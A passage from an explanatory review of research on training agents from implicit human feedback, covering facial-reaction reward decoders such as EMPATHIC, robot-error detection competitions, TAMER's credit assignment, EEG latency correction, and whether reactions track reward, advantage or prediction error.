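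Cui and colleagues trained the network four times and averaged the results to even out the randomness of training. Across the 17 observers, its rankings were significantly better than random ones (p = 0.0024), and they were still better without the gesture term (p = 0.0207). A decoder can therefore learn from the game's log alone, without anyone marking gestures.

The p-values show that the decoder's success is unlikely to be luck, but they don't measure its accuracy, and the gap between them doesn't measure how much the annotations helped. The test used new episodes from people already in the training data, so the network could have learned how each observer usually reacts. Recognising a person would not directly reveal the reward, because the bus pursued all three kinds of object in every episode. The result is good evidence for premise 2 in this setting, where the observers had money at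 stake, watched closely and had already supplied training data.

### What happened when parts were removed

Cui and colleagues also trained versions of the network that left out the gesture term, the face measurements or the head measurements, and tuned the settings of each version. The full network had the lowest average loss, both on the data used to decide when to stop training and on the data used to compare the networks, and its loss varied least between observers. The face and head measurements therefore each add information that the other lacks.

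They also tried to do without OpenFace by having an image network called ResNet-18 process the video frames directly. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one frame to the next, then combined its outputs. This end-to-end system failed to achieve a lower loss than a program that ignores the video and always predicts the overall frequency of each reward.

Cui and colleagues' image network did badly even on its training examples, which points to poor settings. They suspect these were a main cause, since the system was too large for a proper search and they had to tune it by hand. They also think they may have had too little data, but a large network with too little data usually memorises its training examples and does badly only on new ones. The failure is therefore weak evidence that hand-built features are necessary. Their small network also overfitted immediately on some other labels,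 such as advantage.

### Error detection as a competition

Most work since then has tried to detect errors instead of rewards. Its main benchmark is the ERR@HRI series of competitions. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 23 employees talking with a robotic well-being coach at work over four weeks. Entrants received facial measurements from OpenFace, 25 voice measurements and 44 body-posture measurements, but no video. Two annotators had marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, and when the person looked awkward. Either counted as an "interaction rupture".

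The organisers supplied recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Pramanick and Rossi (2024), in *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024*, contrast this approach with EMPATHIC's, which flattens the whole window into one list, so the network has to learn the order of events. Their entry used a separate LSTM for each of the face, the voice and the body, because an awkward expression may come slightly before a change of posture. It placed third of the three teams that submitted results.

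Accuracy is a poor guide here because mistakes are rare. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of real cases detected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives accuracy and then macro F1 on the test data. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" classes. The column for a program that always answers "no" follows from the share of time the annotators marked.

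| Target | Always "no" | Spitale and colleagues | Pramanick and Rossi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot mistake | 0.83 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| User awkwardness | 0.77 / 0.43 | 0.73 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.45 |
| Interaction rupture | 0.66 / 0.40 | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.42 |

Pramanick and Rossi's network did little better than always predicting "no". The organisers, Spitale and colleagues, detected mistakes and awkwardness somewhat better with simpler networks, but describe their results as only slightly above chance.

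The winning entry used an ensemble of MiniRocket classifiers, which slide many short patterns along each measurement and feed the matches to a simple classifier. *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI* reports that the entry relied heavily on data about who was speaking when, and that posture data made it worse. This matters for premise 2 because a program can detect some errors without reading any reaction. For example, if a person asks a question and five seconds of silence follow, the robot has probably failed to respond. A system that receives data on when the robot spoke may therefore be a useful error detector and still provide little evidence that people's faces reveal errors. EMPATHIC's decoder cannot detect errors this way because it never receives the agent's state or actions.

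For the next competition, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*) released 581 measurements from 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both powered by large language models. Most of the measurements encoded the transcribed speech. Of the models the organisers tried, including an LSTM and a small transformer, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) worked best. In simulated live use, it detected 40 per cent of the robots' errors but raised 163 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.24.

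In a second part of the competition, teams had to detect when users tried to correct the robot. The random forest classified 97 per cent of the three-second windows correctly, but only about 3 per cent of windows contained a correction, so labelling every window "no correction" would have been about as accurate. In simulated live use, the random forest detected 29 per cent of the corrections. Two teams beat the organisers' model in each part. Cao and colleagues note that users did not react to every error, which limits any detector that depends on reactions.

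Some other error detectors have much better results. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, models trained separately for each of 26 people detected errors with an average accuracy of 93.5 per cent and distinguished successive errors with 84.1 per cent. But the labels counted every frame after the first mistake as an error, so a model could benefit from anything that changed during a session, such as the way a person sat. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* describes a real-time system that uses action units and speech, along with user feedback and the context of the error. It detected errors faster than a system that waited for users to report them, and users preferred it. The extra information makes the system more practical, but it is harder to tell how much the face contributed.

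### Returning to raw video

Pramanick and Rossi recommended that later systems use raw recordings. OpenFace's mistakes carry through to every later step, and its action units may miss subtle facial changes. An image network pretrained on a large set of other images might also need fewer recordings of reactions.

The third competition tested this idea. Parreira and colleagues gave entrants unprocessed webcam video and trained their own networks directly on it. One of these, a convolutional network (the standard design for images) trained on 1,319 clips of 36 people, could barely tell failure videos from uneventful ones. On nine new people it nearly always predicted "failure", so its F1 was 0.892 for failures but only 0.113 for uneventful videos, for a macro F1 of 0.502.

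To predict whether a viewer expected a good or bad outcome, they started from a ResNet-34 pretrained on ordinary photographs, a larger relative of the network that Cui and colleagues had tried. It did only slightly better than guessing, so pretraining on photographs doesn't remove the difficulty, at least with a few dozen people and two-second clips. *Why the face?* tests a different camera, which hangs from the neck and films the chin.

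### Language models as judges of a robot

Another approach is to have a language model predict what a person thinks of a robot. In *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2025) had people on a university campus follow a robot that sometimes headed for its goal, spun on the spot or went the wrong way. The followers rated how competent and surprising the robot was and how clear its intentions were. The researchers then reduced these ratings to high or low.

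The language model's prompt contained the robot's goal and eight seconds of positions for the robot, the follower and nearby pedestrians, written as coordinates, along with a few earlier episodes and their ratings. It included no images. The model then predicted the rating for a new episode without any change to its weights.

With four examples from other people, Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 67 per cent of competence ratings correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A random forest trained on the same four examples got 53 per cent right. With 64 examples, Gemini reached 72 per cent and the random forest 66. For surprise ratings, the two were almost level at 64 examples, with 70 and 69 per cent. The language model's advantage is greatest when labels are scarce, presumably because it has already learned something about how a competent guide moves. Zhang and colleagues chose small, fast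 models so that a robot could use them during an interaction, and current models may do better.

Accuracy improved when the input included the movements of the follower and pedestrians, so the model did not rely only on the robot's path. These movements can also be reactions, as when a follower stops walking. But the prompt states where the robot is supposed to go, so the model could tell that a robot was going the wrong way without using the follower's reaction.

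An earlier study from the same line of research, *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023), included facial expressions, which were informative on their own but less useful than spatial information. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) predicts ratings of competence and intention with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which. It also uses the network to find better behaviours, which raised the perceived competence of poor navigation by 83 per cent. A robot can use such ratings as feedback, but a competence rating covers several seconds of behaviour as a whole, so it doesn't indicate what a single event is worth.

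Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can process images of the face directly. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), two such models described the emotions of people working with a robot. Their descriptions were closer in positive or negative tone to those of human observers than a conventional face classifier's output was. When the comparison covered only emotion labels, the difference was small and not significant.

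How researchers obtain an answer from these models also affects the score. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines a benchmark that requires a written list of exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detects three has to make up the other 22. Using the model's probability of answering "yes" to each emotion avoids this. The model then agrees with an expert more than a second expert does, whereas with the written list it agreed less.

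These models could plausibly replace OpenFace as the source of measurements. However, they output emotions, and Robotaxi's observers smiled after both good and bad events. Even if a model correctly identified amusement, that wouldn't show whether the bus had picked up a passenger or hit a parked car, so a decoder would still have to learn from known rewards how amusement relates to reward.

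## Which event a reaction belongs to

Suppose the Robotaxi bus picks up a passenger, hits a roadblock two seconds later and hits a parked car two seconds after that. The observer frowns once, 3.5 seconds after the pickup. Even if a decoder correctly classifies the frown as displeasure, the agent can learn the wrong thing, because the frown could be a reaction to any of the three events. Deciding which event it belongs to is called credit assignment, and premise 3 is that an agent can do this well enough to learn.

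The frown might be a delayed response to the roadblock, since people need time to see what has happened, understand it and move their faces. The observer might also be anticipating a crash with the parked car, and frown half a second before it happens because she sees the bus turn towards the car. The turn then causes the frown, but she dislikes the crash, and the game's log gives the turn a reward of 0. Or, if the bus has been wandering past passengers for some time, she may frown at its driving in general, when nothing in particular has just happened.

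An agent can allow for delay by looking back from the reaction to earlier events. It has to wait for later events to allow for anticipation. A reaction to a whole stretch of driving has no single cause, so the agent has to divide the reaction among many steps or score the stretch as a unit.

### How TAMER divides up a button press

Researchers first met the delay problem in explicit feedback. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A TAMER agent learns to predict a trainer's button presses for good and bad behaviour, and in state $s$ it chooses the action $a$ with the highest prediction, $\hat{H}(s,a)$. It does not add up future feedback the way other agents add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. Each press should therefore refer to something the agent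 has just done.

In a slow task, the timing of a reaction is enough to identify the action it refers to. Knox and Stone's Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could judge each placement before the next. In their other task, Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer had pressed a key, it had moved on to another action.

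Knox and Stone deal with this by treating the trainer's delay as a random quantity with probability density $f$. If a step began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, the step's credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

A step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step, and the credits of all the recent steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone set the delay density $f$ to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, assuming that nobody responds faster. One density they suggest rises steeply and then tails off, which allows for an occasional slow press. For Mountain Car they used a simpler density, in which all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds are equally likely.

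Suppose a trainer presses the "good" key, worth +1, just as a step ends. The density is 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second, so each step's credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds it spent in the permitted range.

| Time before the press (s) | Seconds between 0.2 and 0.6 | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

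The agent describes each step by a list of numbers, called features. It mixes the features of the four steps in proportion to their credits, and compares its prediction for the mixture with the press. If it predicts 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the four steps, from newest to oldest, its prediction for the mixture is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.2. The error is 0.8. The agent corrects its model in proportion to this error, and steps with more credit contribute more to the correction.

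This calculation assumes that every press refers to a single step. Knox and Stone accept that this is sometimes wrong, but expect little harm because the credit is spread over several steps. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people collected more reward on average over 20 episodes than two versions of a standard algorithm that learned without a trainer.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, applied the idea to an agent that learned the Atari game Bowling from images of the screen. Their agent pairs each press $h$ with every recent step separately and minimises

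$$w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a)-h\big]^2$$

The weight $w$ is the same integral as before, but the delay can now be anywhere between 0.2 and 4 seconds. One press therefore labels nearly four seconds of play, most of which the trainer probably did not have in mind. The method can still work because a harmless action will sometimes precede a "good" press and sometimes a "bad" one, so its labels tend to cancel out. A real mistake mostly precedes "bad" presses. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agents often bowled better than their trainers.

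Neither delay distribution would identify the cause of the frown in the taxi example. None of the three events happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the frown, so the Mountain Car distribution gives them no weight. The Bowling distribution gives equal weight to the pickup and the roadblock, and none to the parked car, which came after the frown. Both distributions rule out anticipation. This is sensible for trainers, who usually wait to see what they are judging, but people also wince at a crash they see coming.

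A keypress also has an exact time, but a face moves continuously, so a system has to work out when a reaction began before it can look for the event that caused it.

### A window after each event

EMPATHIC starts from an event and collects the reaction to it, whereas TAMER starts from the feedback and looks back for the action that prompted it.

Cui and colleagues used the marked gestures to decide how much of the recording to collect. Reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, with a peak about 1.47 seconds after it for some gestures, such as frowns and nods. The early reactions could be anticipation, since observers could see what the bus was approaching, or they could be late reactions to the previous event. Cui and colleagues counted how many events fell near each gesture, which cannot distinguish between these explanations.

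They converted this range into a number of aggregated frames. The random search that chose the network's other settings then tried different values for $k$, the number of frames before the event's frame, and $l$, the number after it. It selected $k = 0$ and $l = 12$, which gives the 13-frame window.

Cui and colleagues don't give the window's length in seconds, but their search went no further than 3.6 seconds past the event. Twelve frames therefore last at most about 3.6 seconds, or 0.3 seconds each, so the full 13-frame window lasts at most about 3.9 seconds. The window is probably longer than 1.5 seconds, since a shorter one would miss many of the frowns and nods.

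The decoder can't produce an estimate until the last of the 13 frames is complete, which may be more than three seconds after the event. This delay does little harm to an agent that records its actions and updates its policy afterwards, but it would be too long for a robot arm that needs to stop before it drops a box into the wrong bin.

The choice of $k = 0$ is only weak evidence that anticipation is unimportant. Each extra frame adds 35 face and 54 head measurements, and so 35 × 64 + 54 × 32 = 3,968 weights, to a network trained on few examples. Going back 2.8 seconds would take at least nine extra frames and about 36,000 extra weights. The search may therefore have excluded the earlier frames because the network overfitted, even if they contained useful information.

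The chosen window also doesn't completely exclude anticipatory reactions. The program calculates head motion from the previous 50 frames of video, so the value at the moment of a crash includes any head-shaking from the 1.7 seconds before it, but an early frown is recorded only if it lasts until the crash.

The network has separate weights for each of the 13 positions in the window, so it can learn that a frown 1.5 seconds after an event is better evidence about that event than one 3.5 seconds after it. In effect, it learns a distribution of delays from the data, whereas TAMER needs one chosen in advance. But it applies the same weights to every observer, so it cannot adjust to someone who reacts unusually slowly.

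### Time aliasing

Besides the rewards at pickups and collisions, Cui and colleagues tried to decode numbers that change from one step to the next, such as advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. The networks overfitted immediately, and none predicted new data better than a program that always gives the average label.

Cui and colleagues suspect time aliasing, in which two nearly identical stretches of recording have different labels because they belong to neighbouring steps. If each aggregated frame lasts 0.3 seconds and each step of the game lasts 0.6 seconds, the windows for two consecutive steps share 11 of their 13 frames. When the bus heads for a passenger on one step (advantage 0) and turns away on the next (advantage −4), the network receives two almost identical recordings labelled 0 and −4.

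The training penalises squared errors, so when the network cannot tell two recordings apart, its best prediction for both is the average, −2, which is wrong by 2 each time. The network can do better only by using the few frames that differ. In a small dataset, those frames may differ only by a blink, and a network that relies on the blink will fail on new recordings.

The failure may have other causes. Cui and colleagues calculated these labels as if the game went on forever, although each episode ended after 200 steps. Observers' facial reactions may also be unrelated to advantage, in which case better timing would not help.

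Pickups and collisions suffer less from aliasing because several uneventful steps usually separate them, and training excludes those steps. This only avoids the problem, because without a log of event times, an agent would have to run the decoder continuously, including on uneventful stretches absent from the decoder's training data. For the sorting robot, which received a new motor command every 25 milliseconds, Cui and colleagues averaged the decoder's output over each trajectory instead of scoring individual moments.

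### When events crowd together

With a window of 3.9 seconds, the clips for the three events in the taxi example also overlap. The pickup's clip runs from 0 to 3.9 seconds, the roadblock's from 2 to 5.9 and the parked car's from 4 to 7.9. If the observer reacts to each event after 1.5 seconds, with a nod, a frown and a grimace, the pickup's clip has the label +6 but contains the frown as well as the nod. The roadblock's clip contains the frown and the grimace, and the parked car's contains only the grimace.

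The nod comes 1.5 seconds into the pickup's clip and the frown comes 3.5 seconds into it, so the network can learn to give the later gesture less weight. This works as long as people's reaction times are fairly consistent. If some observers take 3.5 seconds to react, a gesture at that point in the clip could be a slow response to the pickup or a normal one to the roadblock.

Mistakes of this kind do limited damage if they are random. Suppose that the agent assigns a share $q$ of reactions to a neighbouring event, and that the neighbour is equally likely to involve any kind of object. Let $r_i$ be the average decoded reward for object $i$ with correct timing, and $\bar{r}$ the average over all objects. The agent then obtains an average of $(1-q)r_i + q\bar{r}$ for object $i$, and the difference between two objects is

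$$(1-q)(r_i - r_j)$$

If the agent assigns 30 per cent of reactions to the wrong event, the measured difference shrinks to 70 per cent of its true size but keeps its sign. It then needs about twice as many events to measure the difference equally well, since 1/0.7² is about 2.

Robotaxi nearly meets this condition because it changes policies and places objects at random, so what the bus hits next has little connection to what it hit last.

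In many other tasks, events follow a fixed order. A sorting robot reaches for an object, grasps it, lifts it and lets it go. If people react to the grasp but their faces only change during the lift, the system will attribute the reaction to the lift every time. The simulated mazes of Arakawa and colleagues have a similar structure because each move largely determines the next. Feedback that arrived a step or two late in those mazes lost most of its benefit. Robotaxi's random order, its log of event times and its attentive observers therefore make it a favourable test of premise 3.

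### Slower and faster signals

How close together events can be depends on the signal. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, timed facial reactions to a robot arm that dropped a box of pasta while unpacking a crate. Two annotators went through the videos frame by frame. On average, a person's face began to change 0.5 seconds after the annotators were certain the error was under way, and it took another 11.8 seconds to return to normal.

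The delay is shorter than the 1.47 seconds in Robotaxi, but Stiber and colleagues timed the first visible change in the face, while Cui and colleagues timed the start of recognisable gestures such as a nod. The duration is a bigger problem. If an expression lasts 12 seconds, a frown that the camera records after one event may be left over from a much earlier one. Starting the window at the event doesn't prevent this.

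Stiber and colleagues built an error detector that needs no log of events. Three times a second, a small network classifies the person's facial measurements as a reaction to an error or not, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system adds up the confidence of the error readings among the last 11 readings (3.67 seconds) and reports an error if the total reaches 6. It then takes the time of the earliest error reading in that window as the start of the error.

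This procedure lets the system report an error once it has enough evidence, but assign the error an earlier estimated start, on average 2.37 seconds before the report. In tests on people left out of the training data, the report typically came 3.25 seconds after the error, and the system missed no errors and raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. Those figures exclude four of the 23 participants. Two had no visible reaction, and the other two reacted even when the robot picked up an object normally.

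The detector can also use anticipation. In a later sorting task, one participant reacted before the annotators were sure an error was happening, and the system also reported the error before that point. However, the system only estimates when the reaction began. If the robot does several things in quick succession, something else has to determine which one the person reacted to.

The later system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* uses the robot's status to judge whether a reaction belongs to something the robot did. It flags a possible error when more than half of a four-second window looks like a reaction. It then ignores the reaction unless the robot is moving or has moved within the last three seconds. If the reaction passes this check, the robot pauses and asks, for example, whether everything is going to plan. If the person says that nothing is wrong, the system temporarily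 raises the threshold for flagging another error.

Requiring a majority over four seconds filters out twitches, but also the brief expressions that EMPATHIC's max pooling is meant to keep. The majority vote produces one result for the whole window, so it could not separate events two seconds apart. Asking the user a question partly makes up for this by turning implicit feedback into explicit feedback, but it interrupts the user.

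EEG has much finer timing. In *Latency correction of error-related potentials reduces BCI calibration time*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues detected error-related potentials using only the voltages between 200 and 800 milliseconds after a device moved. At that speed, the responses to the three taxi events would not overlap. But the method requires the exact time of each event. The devices in this experiment moved in separate jumps, 1.7 to 4 seconds apart, whereas a robot arm that drifts smoothly towards the wrong object gives no clear moment to measure from.

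Blood flow responds much more slowly. In Santaniello, Russell and colleagues' *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), the fNIRS signal lagged by 5 to 7 seconds, so the responses to all three taxi events would overlap. The researchers mostly used windows of 5 to 7 seconds, chose the exact length separately for each condition, and labelled each window by the agent's performance at the end of it. Once the agent began to fail, they counted every later action in the episode as a failure.

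Long stretches with the same label make exact timing less important. But just after a failure begins, the window is labelled as failure even though the blood flow in it still mostly reflects the good behaviour before it. This approach is better suited to judging a stretch of behaviour than a single action.

### Correcting a shift in timing

The typical delay can also change from one task to another. *Latency Correction of Event-Related Potentials Between Different Experimental Protocols* gives this as one reason a classifier trained on one EEG experiment usually fails on another. An error-related potential may have the same shape in both experiments but arrive a little later in one.

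Small shifts matter because the classifier uses the voltage at fixed times. If a wave that repeats every 240 milliseconds arrives 60 milliseconds late, it has moved by a quarter of a cycle, so the voltage is near zero at the time when it previously peaked. The same shift would hardly matter to a decoder that uses several seconds of facial expressions.

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2012) proposed a correction and found that it let them reuse old recordings for a new experiment. They later tested it live with 12 people, who watched a cursor, then a simulated robot arm and finally a real one move towards a target. About 30 per cent of the movements went the wrong way. The timing of the brain responses differed by about 60 milliseconds between the cursor and the simulated arm, and by about 41 milliseconds between the simulated arm and the real one.

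To measure the shift, the researchers average the responses to errors in each task and subtract the average response to correct movements. Call the resulting curves $a(t)$ for the old task and $b(t)$ for the new one. The estimated shift is the value of $\delta$ at which the curves match best:

$$d = \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_t a(t)\,b(t+\delta)$$

They then move all the old recordings by $d$ and train the classifier on them together with a few recordings from the new task.

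Six people calibrated the system from scratch for each task, and the other six reused corrected data from the previous task. Calibration continued until the estimated accuracy passed 75 per cent. The group with reused data needed about half as many trials on the simulated arm, and the reduction was similar on the real arm. Iturrate and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups over the following 400 trials.

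This is good evidence that old data can shorten calibration, but weaker evidence for the correction itself, because no group reused the old data without shifting it. Some of the reduction may have come from having more examples.

A single shift per task also cannot correct for variation within the task. *Assessing the influence of latency variability on EEG classifiers* explains that when the delay varies from trial to trial, the average response is lower and more spread out than the individual ones. Its method therefore splits each response into components and aligns the variable ones trial by trial. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, an early part of the error response arrived sooner as the experiment went on, probably because participants got used to the task. A correction that is right at the start of a session may therefore be wrong by the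 end.

A decoder that reads facial reactions could encounter larger shifts in timing. Suppose it learned to detect frowns 1.5 seconds after an event, but people watching the new task frown after half a second. The frown is still inside the window, but at a point where the network has learned to give it less weight. Iturrate and colleagues' method could in principle measure such a shift, but it needs examples from the new task already labelled as errors or correct actions, and an agent deployed on a task with unknown rewards doesn't have those labels.

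## What a reaction measures: reward, advantage or surprise

An agent that matches a frown with the right event must still know what the frown measures. The observer may be reacting to what the event is worth (reward), the quality of the agent's choice (advantage), or the gap between what happened and what she expected (surprise). EMPATHIC labels reactions with rewards, so premise 4 requires that reactions track reward or some quantity from which an agent can recover it.

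### Five quantities at two junctions

The reward $r_t$ is what a single step earns. The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the return that an agent following policy $\pi$ can expect from there on. The action value is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = E\big[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big]$$

Advantage is the difference between the two, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.

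A prediction error also depends on who is watching. Write $\hat V(s)$ for the return that the observer expects from state $s$. Her signed prediction error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

which is positive when things turn out better than she expected. Surprise is the size of the error without its sign, $|\delta_t|$. Some researchers measure surprise instead by how improbable an event was, whatever it was worth.

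Suppose the Robotaxi bus reaches a junction with a passenger straight ahead. If it turns left, it will certainly hit a roadblock one step later. At another junction, a parked car is straight ahead and a passenger is on the left. The program is equally likely to go straight or turn left at both junctions, but the observer doesn't know this. She has watched the bus go straight for several steps, so she gives it a 90 per cent chance of going straight again. We ignore discounting and everything after the next object to keep the sums short.

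At the first junction, the program's average return is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, but the observer expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 5.3. Picking up the passenger therefore has an advantage of 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and a prediction error of 6 − 5.3 = 0.7. At the second junction, the program's average return is 0.5 and the observer expects −3.9.

| Event | Reward | Action value | Advantage | Signed prediction error | Surprise |
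|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pickup | +6 | +6 | +3.5 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turn away from a passenger | 0 | −1 | −3.5 | −6.3 | 6.3 |
| Unexpected pickup | +6 | +6 | +5.5 | +9.9 | 9.9 |
| Crash seen coming | −5 | −5 | −5.5 | −1.1 | 1.1 |

If faces track reward, observers should look equally pleased after both pickups, and they should not look displeased about the turn until the bus hits the roadblock. If faces track action value, observers should look displeased as soon as the bus turns. If faces track advantage, observers should look somewhat happier about the unexpected pickup than about the expected one. If faces track signed prediction error, the contrasts should be much sharper. Observers should show almost no reaction to the expected pickup, and they should look far more displeased when the bus turns away from a passenger than when it hits a parked car. If faces track only surprise,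 observers should react strongly to both the unexpected pickup and the turn, but their faces should not show which event was good and which was bad.

Advantage and prediction error differ in this example only because the observer misjudges the program. If she knew about the coin, the two columns would be identical. Luck can also make them differ. When a new passenger appears right in front of the bus, the observer's expectations rise, although the bus's actions didn't cause the passenger to appear there.

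Reward and prediction error are harder to tell apart in Robotaxi. The three rewards add up to zero, and the bus pursued all three kinds of object equally often, so an observer who couldn't predict the next object would expect a reward of 0, and her prediction error at each pickup or collision would equal the reward. Observers could in fact see where the bus was heading, but whatever they expected, the error is never negative for a passenger, which gives the highest reward, and never positive for a parked car, which gives the lowest. Only the error for a roadblock can have either sign, negative if the observer expected a passenger and positive if she expected a parked car. A decoder that ranks the three objects correctly could therefore be decoding either reward or prediction error.

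The recordings are evidence that faces show more than surprise. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, whereas either kind of event can be surprising. Smiles followed both, so they could be reactions to surprise, but amusement would explain them equally well.

### The other labels that Cui and colleagues tried

Cui and colleagues trained networks on several labels besides reward: the action value and advantage of each action, under both the bus's own policy and the optimal one; a yes-or-no label for whether the action was optimal; and a quantity they called surprise. They estimated the values by simulating how the game might continue from each point.

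All these networks overfitted and did no better on new data than guessing the average. Their failures are poor evidence that faces track reward, because the reward networks trained only on pickups and collisions, while the other labels covered every step of the game, where time aliasing is much worse. A fairer test would label the same pickups and collisions with reward in one run and with advantage or prediction error in another. Robotaxi is also poorly suited to detecting reactions to long-term value because, as Cui and colleagues point out, the bus's actions have little long-term effect on its return.

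The label called surprise has a further problem. Cui and colleagues defined it as

$$S(s,a) = Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)$$

where $\pi_b$ is the bus's policy and the star marks the optimal one. Both terms refer to the same action and differ only in how the agent drives afterwards. $S$ is therefore never above zero, and it measures how much the bus's later driving will cost compared with perfect driving. What the observer expected does not enter into it. If the bus has the same prospects after an expected pickup as after an unexpected one, $S$ is the same for both. A network that fails to predict $S$ has not shown anything about broken expectations.

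The appendix also prints the same expression, $R(s,a) + V^*(s')$, for both action values, which would make $S$ zero for every action. This is probably a misprint, since the network could not have overfit labels that were all zero. The expression for the bus's policy should probably end in $V^{\pi_b}(s')$.

### What error-related potentials signal

EEG researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether their recordings track reward, advantage or surprise. Their experiments control participants' expectations much more tightly than Robotaxi does.

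Error-related potentials are a family of responses recorded when people make a mistake, when they get feedback that they were wrong, when a machine they are using makes an error, and when they watch an agent make one. The best-known, the error-related negativity, begins as the muscles start the wrong movement and peaks about 80 milliseconds later. *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) reviews experiments in which this response was larger when people had more reason to be accurate, and in which it was largest when they used both the wrong hand and the wrong finger.

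A similar wave follows bad news. In one experiment Holroyd and Coles describe, people pressed a button when they thought a second had passed, then learned whether they had been close enough. News of a miss produced the wave, some time after the movement was over. The wave therefore doesn't depend on making the wrong movement, so it may also appear in someone who only watches.

Holroyd and Coles proposed that the wave reflects a negative prediction error. They drew on recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys that earned a reward by pressing a lever when a green light came on. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the reward arrived. After the monkeys had learned the task, the burst came with the light, and the reward produced none. If the reward then failed to appear, firing dropped when it was due. $\delta$ behaves the same way. Once the light predicts the reward, $\hat V$ rises at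 the light, and an expected reward adds no further error. In their theory, the drop in dopamine reaches the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the frontal lobes. It produces the wave there when the brain first detects that the consequences of an action are worse than expected.

In the taxi example, such a response would follow the turn away from the passenger and would be nearly absent at the crash, which the observer expected. A decoder applied only at collisions would miss much of the observer's displeasure.

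Some details of the theory are in doubt. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* describes the evidence for a link with dopamine as mixed. But an EEG response could still track prediction errors through another mechanism. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) reports that the reward positivity, a rise in voltage after good news, shifts from outcome to cue as predicted.

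Engineers who use these signals often treat them as judgments of actions. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded five people silently watching an agent play three simple games, and treated each error-related potential as a sign that the agent's last move was not the best one available. In one game, the agent moved through a maze and was rewarded only at the end, for winning or losing, so a brain response to a wrong turn cannot be a response to immediate reward. It could reflect a negative advantage, or a prediction error in an observer who expected the agent to go the right way.

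A person's reaction to an agent's mistake could also reflect its rarity, if the agent seldom makes one. In Iturrate and colleagues' cursor and robot-arm experiment, for example, wrong movements were less common than correct ones. Decoding accuracy alone does not show whether the classifier detects that a movement was bad or that it was unusual.

### Better or worse, more or less

Many experiments on feedback use money, and the bad outcome is often not winning any, so an outcome that is worse than expected is also less than expected. In 2013, Talmi, Atkinson and El Deredy separated the two by using physical pain as well as reward, in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*. The feedback-related negativity appeared when pain was omitted, just as it did when a reward was omitted. If it marked bad news, it should have appeared when people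 received pain that they might have escaped. Talmi and colleagues concluded that the response tracks salience, meaning whether something important has happened, good or bad.

Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, found a similar pattern with losses. The voltage was more negative when a loss did not occur than when it did. A robot that interpreted this signal as disapproval would treat narrowly avoiding a crash as a bad outcome, like missing a passenger.

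In *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials*, Stewardson and Sambrook found a possible reason why laboratories disagree. People passively received good and bad outcomes in the four earlier studies that favoured salience, including that of Talmi and colleagues, whereas participants in two studies that favoured value chose actions that affected the outcome.

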